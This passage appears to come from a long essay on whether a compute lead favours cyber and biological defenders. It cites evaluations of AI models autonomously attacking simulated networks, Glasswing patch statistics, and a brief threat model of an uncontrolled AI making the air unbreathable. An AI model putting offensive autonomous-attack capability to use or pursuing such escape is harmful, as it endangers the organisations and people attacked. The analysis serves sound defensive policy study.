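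Whether growth ever favours defence also depends on how many of the flaws it finds the defender repairs. Let *r* be the share it repairs, and let *y* be the share of all flaws that each side finds when their efforts are equal. The attacker then has 100 × *y* × (1 − *ry*) usable flaws. This number rises until *y* reaches 1/(2*r*) and then falls. But *y* can't exceed 1, so in this example, if the defender repairs half or less of what it finds, the attacker gains usable flaws whenever equal efforts by both sides raise *y*.

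Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, expect AI to push software security in this direction. As language models make reports of possible flaws easy to produce, the bottleneck becomes checking the reports, deciding which matter, and writing and releasing repairs. In open-source projects, reports can multiply quickly without a matching increase in maintainers' time and money. Compute can help with some of this, since models also write repairs, but someone still has to make sure a repair won't stop a hospital's systems from working, and then install it.

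The example also assumes that each side's discoveries are independent of the other's. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that overlapping discoveries would help the defender, and that automated tools might overlap more than human researchers do. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from a test of ten inexpensive AI models on 95 known flaws. Of these, 21 were found by every model, 11 by none, and the other 63 by only some. A single run of a model found, on average, only 68% of the flaws that the same model found in four runs, so an attacker using the defender's own model would probably find some flaws that the defender had missed. The overlap may be smaller in practice, because the researchers told the models which files to examine.

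### When new code keeps adding flaws

Programmers keep adding code to real software, and AI helps them write it faster, so the stock of flaws isn't fixed at 100. A defender who has found nearly every flaw this month may have a new backlog next month. To reach the stage where growth favours defence, the defender has to find and repair flaws faster than new ones appear.

Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, model flaws as a queue, which each flaw leaves when a defender patches it or an attacker exploits it. In one of their examples, five flaws arrive per unit of time and attackers exploit 2.06 of them, or about 41%. If everything becomes four times as fast, including the arrival of new flaws, the number of open flaws at any moment stays the same. Attackers still exploit about 41% of flaws, but because four times as many arrive,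 they now exploit 8.24 per unit of time. If everything except patching speeds up, attackers exploit 13.23 of the 20 flaws that arrive, or about 66%.

*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models attackers who also draw other attackers to a flaw, for example by sharing a working method. The average number of attacks per flaw stays finite only if the growth rate of the crowd of attackers is below both the rate at which the defender discovers flaws and the defender's spare patching capacity (the rate at which it can patch minus the rate at which new flaws arrive). In the paper's example, with a crowd growth rate of 0.15, a discovery rate of 0.25 and a spare patching capacity of 0.20, each flaw suffers 34 attacks on average.

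Cosandal and colleagues next double the AI abilities of both sides. Spare patching capacity rises to 1.20, which is ample, so repair is no longer the defender's problem. Discovery is now too slow, because its rate rises only to 0.50 while the crowd's growth rate rises to 0.55. Most flaws are still attacked a limited number of times, but a few stay hidden so long that the average number of attacks becomes infinite.

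This result depends heavily on Cosandal and colleagues' assumption that attackers attract one another twice as fast but don't finish and leave any faster. This mismatch is why the crowd's growth rate nearly quadruples. If attackers also finish twice as fast, the same formula gives about 7 attacks per flaw, compared with the original 34. Doubling both sides' abilities could therefore make the defender much safer or much less safe, depending on which steps AI speeds up.

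### When defence gives attackers something to work on

The models so far treat attack and defence as separate efforts, but attackers also study the defences in front of them. If a bank comes to rely on an AI filter to catch fraudulent emails, criminals have more reason to learn what the filter misses. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, builds a model around this kind of adaptation. Let *a* and *d* be the intensity with which the attacker and the defender use AI. The odds of a successful attack are

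odds = original odds × *h*(*a*) / (1 + *δ*(*a*) × *d* × *s*)

Here *h* is the extra power AI gives to attacks, *s* is the breadth of the defender's information about threats, and *δ* is the effectiveness of each unit of defensive AI, which falls as the attacker uses more AI to evade it.

Bono then defines an arms race ratio, *R*. It divides the increase in the chance of a breach from one more unit of attacking AI by the decrease from one more unit of defensive AI:

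*R* = *h*′(1 + *δds*)/(*hδs*) + |*δ*′|*d*/*δ*

Here *h*′ and *δ*′ are the rates at which *h* and *δ* change as the attacker adds AI. When *R* is below 1, an extra unit of defence does more good than an extra unit of attack does harm. The term before the plus sign reflects how AI makes attacks more powerful. The term after it, which Bono calls the erosion premium, reflects the attacker's gain from making existing defences less effective. This premium is zero when the defender has deployed no AI, because there is nothing to erode, and it grows as the defender invests.

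With invented values of *h*′/*h* = 0.3, *δs* = 1 and |*δ*′|/*δ* = 0.2 at a fixed level of attack, the formula becomes *R* = 0.3 + 0.5*d*. With no defensive AI, *R* is 0.3, so the first unit of defence is worth more than three units of attack. *R* rises to 0.8 after one unit of defence and 1.3 after two, so the defender's own investment has eliminated its early advantage.

However, more than half of that rise comes from ordinary diminishing returns rather than adaptation, since each unit of defence lowers the risk by less than the one before. An *R* above 1 also doesn't mean that the defender should stop. More defence still lowers the chance of a breach if the attacker does nothing new, and a richer defender may be able to add enough to gain ground anyway. If it can add nine units for every one the attacker adds, it gains ground while *R* is below 9, but a large lead can't guarantee that *R*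 will stay there. Bono also shows that, under certain conditions, the contest settles at the same level of spending wherever it starts, though that level may be expensive for both sides.

The number of systems to protect may matter as much as the amount of AI. Suppose that a defender can process only a fixed amount of information about threats and must divide it among ten systems. If a warning about one system is useless for the others, the starting value of *R* rises tenfold, from 0.3 to 3. If each warning is half as useful on the other nine systems as on its own, *R* is only about 0.55, and if it is fully useful everywhere, *R* stays at 0.3. More compute could raise the limit, because AI can read alerts that human analysts have no time for. But AI can't read warnings that other companies don't share. Bono expects companies to share too little, because each bears the burden of its own sharing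 while everyone benefits.

### Encryption and the limits of brute force

In encryption, growth on both sides clearly favours the defender. The sender scrambles a message with a secret key, a string of ones and zeros, and an attacker with no better method has to try every possible key. Each added bit doubles the number of possible keys, but using a longer key takes the defender only slightly more computation. If the attacker's compute grows a thousandfold, ten extra bits cancel the gain, because they multiply the number of keys by 2^10, or 1,024.

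A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values. A machine that tried a billion billion of them every second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all. A cheap phone can therefore protect a message from a government's largest data centre, and the defender needs no lead in compute.

This protection lasts only as long as the attacker has to guess. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) reported that each company, while testing unreleased AI models, had discovered weak points in some of the cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. These weak points are mathematical and have always existed. The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They say there is no immediate threat to the public and that the newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, are unaffected because they rely on different mathematics.

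An insight like this can help an attacker more than any number of chips. Suppose a shortcut reduced the work of breaking a cipher from 2^128 steps to 2^64. The attacker would need 18 billion billion times fewer steps. Defenders usually respond to faster hardware by adding a few bits to the key, but that would not come close to offsetting the shortcut.

Compute still played a part by training and running the models involved, but it helped with research rather than guessing. The head start went to companies that told the US government and restricted access to what they had found. They then ran into the same difficulty as the defender with 100 flaws. Anthropic and OpenAI will need until the first half of 2027 to replace the cryptography in their own systems, even after bringing forward work that had been several years away. Many other organisations have to make the same change, and new encryption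 can't protect old messages that an attacker has already copied. The companies also warn that "American labs are not the only research labs", so the time available may be short.

### Has cheaper computing shifted the balance before?

Maxwell Tabarrok argues that the offence-defence balance rarely changes, even when technology changes enormously. The cost of computing has fallen about ten-million-fold since the 1970s, yet hackers have neither disappeared nor overwhelmed the internet. The rate of deaths in war shows almost no long-run trend between 1400 and 2013, although armies went from swords and horses to tanks and aircraft. He tentatively suggests that this is because attackers also have to defend themselves. An invader has to hold the land it takes, and a hacker has to keep other people out of his own computers, so a technology that makes attack easier also creates new problems for the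 attacker. Tabarrok thinks anyone who expects AI to upset the balance needs strong evidence.

O'Keefe (2024) replied in *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* that deaths in war are a poor measure of the balance, because strong defences can make a war longer and bloodier, as they did in the First World War. O'Keefe also thinks the average hides a worrying trend in the extremes. Wars that killed more than 1 in every 1,000 of the world's people were unknown before 1600 and have happened several times a century since. One reader objected that this trend may have less to do with weapons than with the number of countries fighting at once. For example, the English Civil War killed perhaps 4.5% of the country's population but barely changed the world total.

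O'Keefe's more important objection is that a brief advantage can be enough for an attacker to win. Stronger neighbours have conquered or destroyed many societies, and it did not help those societies that the balance between attack and defence later recovered. The long-run average of that balance could stay level through all of those conquests.

Tabarrok's explanation applies best to rival states, because they have territory and computers of their own to protect. It applies much less to a terrorist who doesn't expect to survive. It may not apply at all to an AI outside human control, which might not share human weaknesses. O'Keefe gives the example of an AI that doesn't need to breathe and makes the air unbreathable.

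The computing example is also weaker evidence than it seems. Cheaper chips reached attackers and defenders alike, so we can learn little from the past fifty years about what happens when one side has nine times as many chips as the other. For most of that time, skilled people also had to do much of the work of finding flaws, so a ten-million-fold fall in the cost of computing led to a much smaller increase in searching. AI models that look for flaws on their own turn compute into search far more directly. Both sides could now move from an effort of 0.1 to 3 in a few years, and whether that leaves 5 usable flaws or 50 would depend on how quickly defenders can make repairs.

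## What does the evidence from cybersecurity show?

Cybersecurity is the easiest field in which to test whether more compute brings safety. Researchers can build a practice network, let an AI model attack it with a fixed number of tokens and count how far it gets. In these tests a larger token budget helps the attacker, but each further gain takes more tokens than the last. The evidence on defence comes mostly from real software, where AI now finds flaws much faster than people repair them.

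### What more tokens buy an attacker

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has built a simulated company network of about 20 computers. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

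Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens, and performance was still improving at that limit. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model finished the attack with fewer than 30 million tokens.

AISI found a more general pattern in a set of shorter exercises with budgets of up to 50 million tokens. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, success rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points:

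success rate = *c* + *b* × log₂(tokens)

In AISI's example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. The budget doubles about 4.6 times between those two figures, so *b*, the gain per doubling, is about 5.4 points. Nine times as many tokens, which is roughly the American lead over China in compute, would add about 17 points. The attacker would need 81 times the original budget to gain another 17.

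A shortage of compute would therefore weaken attackers but not stop them, and few would be short of it anyway. AISI's 50-million-token runs cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, which a criminal can afford even if defenders own far more chips.

The practice networks are easier targets than many real ones. They have no human defenders or defensive software, and the model starts with access to the network and faces no penalty for setting off alarms. CAISI (2026), AISI's American counterpart, adds that the network was deliberately built with a path for the attacker to follow. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could take over small, weakly defended networks, but couldn't say how it would do against well-defended ones.

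Results on the same network have improved quickly. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, and completed a second network, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10. By August, the best American models were completing the first network in 6 or 7 of 10 attempts.

Open-weight models, which criminals can run unmonitored, aren't far behind the frontier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at 4 to 7 months in July 2026, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. AISI and CAISI then tested Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had announced as open-weight. It finished the network once in 10 attempts, just over three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

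| Model | Results published | Complete attacks in 10 attempts | Average steps completed, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 | not stated |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 | not stated |
| GLM-5.2 (open weights) | July 2026 | 0 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 (announced as open-weight) | July 2026 | 1 | 17 |

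Despite its one success in ten, Kimi K3 is still behind the best American models, which averaged 28.5 steps. In a separate test on 41 known flaws in browser software, those models achieved the most serious outcome, running code of their choice, on an average of 20 flaws, while Kimi K3 never did. But a criminal with many possible victims may not need a reliable model, since they lose little when an attempt fails.

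### Is security a spending contest?

The day after AISI published its first results for Mythos Preview, Drew Breunig argued in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* that to make a system secure, defenders must use more tokens finding its flaws than attackers will use exploiting them. He compared this to the "proof of work" behind some cryptocurrencies, where computers compete by guessing and whoever makes the most guesses usually wins. If he is right, security depends on who has more compute, much as Zuckerberg expects.

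Breunig put the price of one 100-million-token attempt with Mythos Preview at $12,500, or $125,000 for all ten. He expected software developers to add a stage to their work in which AI searches finished code for flaws until the budget runs out. He also thought that widely used open-source software might become safer than code a company writes for itself, because many companies could pay to search it. Attackers would also have more reason to search it, since one flaw would let them into many systems.

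The programmer Salvatore Sanfilippo replied on his blog, antirez, that proof of work is the wrong comparison. Enough guesses will eventually solve a cryptocurrency puzzle, but a weak model may never find a flaw in a piece of code, because after enough runs it only repeats approaches it has already tried. His example was a flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that arises only when several small mistakes combine. Weak models sometimes flagged a problem nearby, but in his own trials they never identified how the mistakes combined. He expected the winners to be those with better models and earlier access to them.

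AISI's results support Sanfilippo's claim that the model matters. The newer version of Mythos Preview finished twice as often as the first on the same token budget. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled with plenty of tokens left. AISI also found that as the budget grows, the number of tokens used per success falls at first and then rises, because the extra tokens increasingly go to attempts that have already gone wrong.

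But Breunig was right that volume matters. Even the best models needed tens of millions of tokens to finish the network, and performance had not levelled off at 100 million. AISI also found that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones. With a budget of 2.5 million tokens, the best models could complete exercises that take an expert about 2 hours, at an 80% success rate. Raising the budget to 50 million extended this to about 14 hours. An attacker or defender with both a better model and more compute therefore gains more than either advantage alone would suggest.

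Breunig's price of $125 per million tokens, or $12,500 for a 100-million-token run, looks too high. AISI estimated in July that a run of that length cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Mythos Preview cost more per token than these models, but Breunig also seems to have priced every token at the same high rate. Many of the tokens an AI agent uses come from rereading its own earlier work, and companies usually bill those at a steep discount, so a real run was probably much cheaper.

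More importantly, AISI hasn't tested the rule itself. It measured how far attackers got through networks that already had a way in, not whether a defender who searches longer leaves attackers with less to find. That depends on how much the two sides' discoveries overlap. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, imagines a defender who has blocked a million possible methods of attack and an attacker who knows only a thousand. If both draw their methods at random from the same pool and the defender has blocked 99% of it, about ten of the attacker's thousand will still work. But if the defender has a better model that finds everything the attacker's model finds, none will work, and the defender can win without spending more. In tests by Simecek and colleagues, models found many of the same flaws but not all, which suggests that reality lies between these two cases.

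### Who has to cover more ground?

In a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Andrew Lohn lists nine arguments that cyber conflict favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders, and considers how AI would change each. In *Tipping the Scales*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, Caleb Withers (2025) is more worried that AI will help attackers, partly because of the cost of inference. Older automated security tools needed little computation, so defenders could run them everywhere. If the best AI models stay expensive to run, defenders may be unable to afford them for every system they must protect, while an attacker can still afford to use one on a few chosen targets.

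Suppose a country depends on 1,000 different programs and a thorough search of each one costs $12,500. The defenders need $12.5 million to search them all, but an attacker can pick one program and search it just as thoroughly for $12,500. A defender with nine times the attacker's budget could search only nine programs. If a search costs $85, the ratio is still 1,000 to 1, but the defenders' total falls to $85,000, which a government could easily afford. The absolute price can therefore matter more than the compute lead. Since the price of a given ability is falling by about 13-fold a year, the problem Withers describes should be worst for the newest and most expensive models.

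Defenders facing criminals, who mostly lack those models, may be able to wait for the price to fall, but those facing a rival state can't, because it can pay frontier prices and pick its targets. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* cites assessments that China already has models with similar abilities or will within about a year. Withers notes that Chinese state hackers have already placed themselves inside American infrastructure so they could disrupt it in a crisis. He adds that sophisticated attacks take months of planning, which helps explain why cyberattacks played only a modest part in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. If AI removed that delay, a state could time attacks on power and communications to coincide with an invasion.

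Lohn describes one situation in which defenders benefit directly from more compute. They can install powerful machines inside their own network to study anything suspicious. An intruder has to run a small model on the victim's computers or exchange data with a larger one elsewhere, and either may give the intruder away. This advantage disappears when the attacker is looking for flaws in open-source code, because anyone can download the code and search it on their own computers.

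Defenders also have advantages that have little to do with compute. They can share what they learn, keep backups and slow down dangerous actions, for example by requiring human approval before anyone can delete many files. CSET, Lohn's research centre, thinks defenders could gain more from AI than attackers if they use such delays well and keep up with newly discovered flaws.

However, attackers can tolerate more failure than defenders. A criminal can try again if an AI agent crashes, but a defender's AI may cause the damage an attacker wanted if it shuts down the wrong machine. Lohn gives the example of CrowdStrike, a security company whose faulty update grounded airlines in 2024. Defenders also wait for approvals and budgets that small criminal groups don't need. Lohn gives no single answer on which side AI will help more, because attackers and defenders have too many different goals.

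### Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched on 7 April 2026, is the largest public test so far of whether defenders can use an early lead. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations, rather than releasing it to everyone, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had anything similar. *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reports that the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws by June. Anthropic then extended access to about 150 more organisations.

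Some large software companies seem to have used the head start well. In an early update, Anthropic reported that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times the usual number of patches, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. These companies have their own engineers to repair their products. But outsiders cannot see most of this work, so the evidence comes largely from the companies taking part.

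Flaws are easier to track in open-source software. Volunteers or small teams, known as maintainers, look after much of this software, and businesses and governments everywhere depend on it. Anthropic has itself searched more than 1,000 open-source projects for flaws, and it uses a public dashboard to track what happens to those it finds (Anthropic, 2026).

| Stage, as of 2 November 2026 | Number of findings |
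|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

Anthropic also publishes a ledger listing each flaw it has reported or plans to report. VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, analysed the ledger in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). The ledger listed only 217 flaws as fixed, 15 more than in September. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) compares this with 4,866 other flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers.

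In *Glasswing*, Cornelißen (2026) checked VulnCheck's numbers against Anthropic's and found them accurate but incomplete. The dashboard's figure of 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, whatever its status in the ledger. By that count, maintainers have patched about 12% of the flaws Anthropic reported, compared with about 4% by VulnCheck's count. Neither count includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft fix in their own products. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells data about software flaws and ends its article by advertising its products.

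Even on the more generous count, the backlog is growing. A dashboard entry quoted by Openwall (2026) shows that maintainers had patched 97 of 1,596 reported flaws by 22 May. Over the next five months or so, Anthropic reported about 650 more flaws a month and maintainers patched about 100. The backlog of unpatched flaws roughly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. At 100 patches a month, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear it, even if Anthropic reported nothing more.

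People are the bottleneck both at Anthropic and among the maintainers who receive its reports. Anthropic says human review limits how fast it can report flaws, and that it knows of real ones it hasn't had the capacity to pass on. In October it launched a scanner that lets maintainers request a search and check the results themselves. It also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for them. Both measures reduce Anthropic's backlog but add to the maintainers' work.

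A lot of that work may be wasted. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a very widely used program for transferring data. According to Poireault, he received 45 reports from Anthropic, and of the 34 he had analysed by early November, 19 weren't flaws and 6 were confirmed as low-severity flaws. These results can't be compared directly with the 94.2% of reviewed findings that outside firms confirmed as real. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the 94.2% includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. It also covers only the sixth of all findings that the firms reviewed. Curl may also be unusual because so many people have already searched it for flaws.

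Cornelißen runs a much smaller AI search for flaws, which has reported 120 in 15 projects. Maintainers have fixed 80% of them. He attributes this rate to checking each flaw before reporting it and supplying evidence that others can reproduce. He is describing his own service, and maintainers can handle 120 reports more easily than 5,000. Still, the fix rate suggests that some of the money Anthropic spends on searching would do more good if spent on checking and repair.

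Glasswing was still of some use, since the flaws existed before Anthropic found them and the project led to 629 patches. But having a leading model and one of the world's largest AI companies behind it helped the project find many possible flaws much more than it helped get them repaired.

### How many flaws do attackers use?

The surge in discoveries extends well beyond Glasswing. VulnCheck counted 93,450 newly published software flaws in 2026 by 9 November, compared with the more than 40,000 that CyberScoop reported for all of 2025. In a mid-year forecast described in APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026), forecasters had expected about 66,000 for all of 2026. They attributed the growth both to AI and to changes in how organisations report flaws.

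So far, attackers have used few published security flaws. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) counted 495 flaws for which the first evidence of real attacks appeared in the first half of 2026. That equals 1.4% of the number published in that period, down from 1.9% a year earlier. Attackers had used no larger a share of the flaws found with AI (14 of 1,061, or 1.3%).

These numbers are evidence against the fear that every newly discovered flaw soon leads to an attack. However, the 1.4% figure implies that only about 35,000 of this year's flaws had appeared by the end of June. About 58,000 more appeared in the next four months or so, at more than double the monthly rate, and the half-year figures don't cover attacks that used them. The share of flaws that attackers exploit can also fall while the number of attacks rises. VulnCheck can count only attacks that somebody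 has noticed, which probably excludes some of the most skilled attacks by state hackers.

VulnCheck credits Anthropic with finding 442 of the flaws published this year and knows of attacks on only two. It takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But there would also be few attacks if maintainers had repaired the flaws in time, which was the purpose of the project.

### Why a hospital may stay unprotected

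Suppose a large AI company finds a serious flaw in software that hospitals use. After the software's maker releases a patch, each hospital still has to install it. Anthropic warns that its count of patched flaws doesn't show how many users have installed the patches.

Installing security updates can be slow, partly because organizations such as hospitals can't restart their systems whenever an update arrives. The ratings agency Moody's found that flaws under active attack typically take three months to patch, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Open-weight models trail the frontier by 4 to 7 months, so a three-month delay uses up much of the defenders' head start.

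Attackers can look for the organisations that are slowest to patch. Lohn observes that a ransomware gang doesn't need to break into a particular hospital and can choose the one with the worst defences. If 950 of 1,000 hospitals install a patch in time, the country has done well by most standards, but the gang still has 50 to choose from. In the United States, state and local bodies run much of the critical infrastructure, and small organisations can't afford large security teams. AISI's practice network has nobody monitoring it, so it may be a fairly realistic model of a small water utility at night.

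The price of running AI probably isn't what stops such places from defending themselves. At AISI's estimate of $85 for a 100-million-token run, a utility could do one every month for about $1,000 a year. It would still need someone who could tell which warnings mattered and which machines were safe to change. AISI mostly recommends basic precautions: installing updates, limiting access and keeping good records of network activity.

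Lohn thinks AI could eventually provide much of the missing expertise. If expert-level systems become widely available, small organisations could have their networks monitored day and night, and might become harder targets than large companies because they have fewer machines to protect. But the AI would have to be reliable enough to act without an expert checking it, and attackers would try to deceive it. Lohn also warns against letting automation replace manual controls and the skills to use them. If a water utility's staff can still work the pumps by hand, they can limit the damage from an attack that greater computing power failed to prevent.

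## Can defence be sped up without speeding up attack?

The same chips can be used for attack or defence, so buying more of them may not make anyone safer. Some researchers would rather speed up technologies that help defenders much more than attackers. A good air filter, for example, removes a virus from a classroom however much computing power the attacker has. With enough protection of this kind, it would matter less who was ahead in compute.

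### From Bostrom to Buterin

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom doubted that governments could permanently ban a dangerous but profitable technology, since somebody would eventually develop it. But he thought they could influence which technologies came first. He proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that make other technologies less dangerous. In biology, he wanted to promote vaccines, drugs, protective gear and sensors, and to delay biological weapons for as long as possible.

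Bostrom still saw value in superiority. He thought a technology that advanced attack and defence equally was neutral for security unless responsible countries developed it. Then it could increase "our technological superiority over our potential enemies". He also wanted superintelligence to arrive early because it could help people deal with other dangers. Zuckerberg and Anthropic could accept most of this. People who now prefer defensive technology to superiority mostly doubt that anyone can count on the leading country or company to be responsible and stay that way.

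Clean energy is the usual precedent. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, propose changing the relative timing of technologies in AI and synthetic biology, as governments have done for climate change. Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, a chapter partly based on that work, notes that the price of a solar panel has fallen by about 20% each time the total number shipped has doubled. At that rate, ten doublings cut the price to about a tenth. Early support for solar power therefore made it cheaper for all later buyers, including those with no interest in the climate.

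Sandberg also gives an example of how much the order of technologies can matter. Vaccines could have come before long sea voyages, and they could then have prevented the huge epidemics that European ships brought to the Americas.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, gave the idea its current name, d/acc, in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He was responding partly to effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that wants to speed up technological progress in general. The "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential, because he wants protection that doesn't depend on a powerful protector. One of his examples is Switzerland, whose mountains make it hard to invade and can't be turned by a ruler against the people who live there. He thinks the mountains helped the country stay free while leaving most power with its cantons.

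He divides defence into four kinds.

| Kind of defence | Some of Buterin's examples |
|---|---|
| Large-scale physical | Infrastructure that still works when supply chains fail, such as satellite internet |
| Biological | Clean indoor air, early detection of outbreaks, vaccines that many places can make |
| Cyber | Safer browsers and operating systems, security chips, cryptography |
| Information | Corrections on social media, prediction markets, warnings about scams |

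Cyber and information defence differ in how easily people can agree on who is attacking. Nearly everyone would agree that someone who empties a stranger's account is a thief, but people may disagree about which political claims are false. Buterin therefore likes Community Notes, a system on Twitter that favours corrections approved by users from across the political spectrum.

### Why not speed up everything?

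Buterin shares much of the accelerationists' enthusiasm. He points out that on a chart of life expectancy, even the world wars look small beside a century of gains from food, sanitation and medicine, and he blames slow regulators for many avoidable deaths. But he treats AI as an exception because it may become a new kind of mind more capable than ours. He also thinks enthusiasm for military technology depends on the assumption that the dominant power will be on the right side in most conflicts, "now and in the future". Zuckerberg's rule that defenders must always have more compute depends on the same assumption.

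In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), Buterin explains why he wants defence, decentralisation and acceleration together. If people spread powerful AI widely without strengthening defences, he expects either a catastrophe or a protector who takes permanent control. But a central authority put in charge of defence may itself be the danger. And if careful people stop developing technology, those who cheat get ahead. He calls Aschenbrenner's plan for a decisive American lead "risky" because it could combine the dangers of a race with those of concentrated power.

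In nine small polls on social media, Buterin asked whether people would rather see advanced AI controlled by a single group or delayed ten years for everyone. Most respondents chose the delay in every poll, whether the group was a company, a government or an international body. His followers don't represent the public, but the results suggest that a plan to put one defender far ahead of everyone else could meet resistance even among people who like technology.

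### Which technologies pass?

Sandberg thinks this approach works best when a technology acts directly on the danger, improves something that already exists and can spread widely. It works worst for general-purpose technologies, because nobody can predict all their effects. Compute is about as general-purpose as a technology can be, so a new data centre doesn't count as defensive just because some of its chips will run security software.

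When choosing what to speed up, a government could ask whether attackers would gain as much from a tool as defenders would, whether the tool needs the most advanced AI models, and whether it protects users who take no action. The last question matters because many hospitals and water utilities are slow to install even a free security update.

Air disinfection does well on all of these. Buildings can use better ventilation, filters or far-UVC lamps, which emit ultraviolet light that can disable airborne viruses while people are in the room. Clean air is of almost no use to an attacker, and running a filter doesn't require an advanced AI model. It protects everyone in the room, whether or not they know about the virus, and can work before scientists have identified the threat. But somebody has to pay for the equipment in millions of buildings and maintain it.

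Disease surveillance is cheaper to start. Laboratories can look for genetic traces of viruses in sewage, and software can search public reports for signs of an unusual illness, though these warnings only protect people if someone acts on them. Surveillance gives attackers little help, but a government could misuse health data to watch its citizens. Buterin proposes cryptography that lets people contribute data without revealing who they are. AI may help analysts notice unfamiliar patterns, but much of the work doesn't need a frontier model.

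Programmers usually check a program by running it on examples, which can't cover every case. A program that reads a single 64-bit number has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and testing a billion per second would take nearly 600 years. Provably secure software relies instead on formal verification, in which programmers write a mathematical proof that the program obeys a stated rule for every input, and a computer checks each step. If the rule is that no user can read another user's files, the proof rules out every flaw in the program that would allow it, so an attacker won't find one however hard he searches.

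The proof covers only the rule that somebody wrote down, and it usually assumes that the hardware works properly. It can't stop a nurse from giving her password to a stranger. Such proofs have also taken a lot of work. The developers of seL4, a core for operating systems, completed one in 2009, but seL4 has fewer than 10,000 lines of code and a modern operating system has tens of millions. AI could greatly reduce that work, and nobody would have to trust the AI, because the checking program rejects flawed proofs. Better models would produce proofs faster, but a finished proof holds even if a rival has a larger data centre.

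Formal verification would also help attackers, since a failed attempt at a proof can reveal a flaw. But a hospital that buys machines with verified software already built in has its protection from the start.

### Biology, where design is the quick part

Scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus that causes COVID-19 on 11 January 2020. Moderna settled the design of its vaccine two days later, and the first volunteer received a dose on 16 March. Britain authorised a similar vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, on 2 December, 326 days after the sequence appeared. Trials, manufacturing and review took nearly all of that time, so an AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved about two days.

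The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research internationally, leads an effort to have a vaccine ready for authorisation within 100 days of identifying a new threat. Almost all of the reduction from 326 days has to come from the steps after design. The coalition and its partners can do some of the work before an outbreak by testing vaccines against related viruses, keeping factories ready and agreeing trial plans with regulators. The 100 days cover only the time to a first authorisation, and vaccinating billions of people takes much longer. Buterin hopes for a month from the start of a pandemic to a vaccine or other protection that people can make locally and take as a nasal spray.

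Whether 100 days is fast enough depends on how quickly the disease spreads. Suppose that each infected person infects three others and that each round of infection takes five days. Starting from one case, the outbreak reaches a million new infections per round after about 63 days. Now suppose that 70% of infections would happen in buildings with clean-air equipment, and that the equipment prevents 60% of those. Each person then infects

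3 × (1 − 0.7 × 0.6) = 1.74

others on average, and the outbreak takes about 125 days to reach the same size. If surveillance detects it on day 20, a 100-day vaccine is ready on day 120, just before that point. Without clean air, the same vaccine would be nearly two months late. A vaccine that took 326 days would be late in both cases.

These numbers are invented, and people in a real outbreak would also change their behaviour. Buterin imagines a scene set in 2042 in which about 60% of people wear masks when an air tester detects the virus and stay at home when they test positive. If this made those people 80% less infectious in the example, each case would lead to 1.74 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.8), or about 0.9, new ones, so the outbreak would shrink before anyone had a vaccine.

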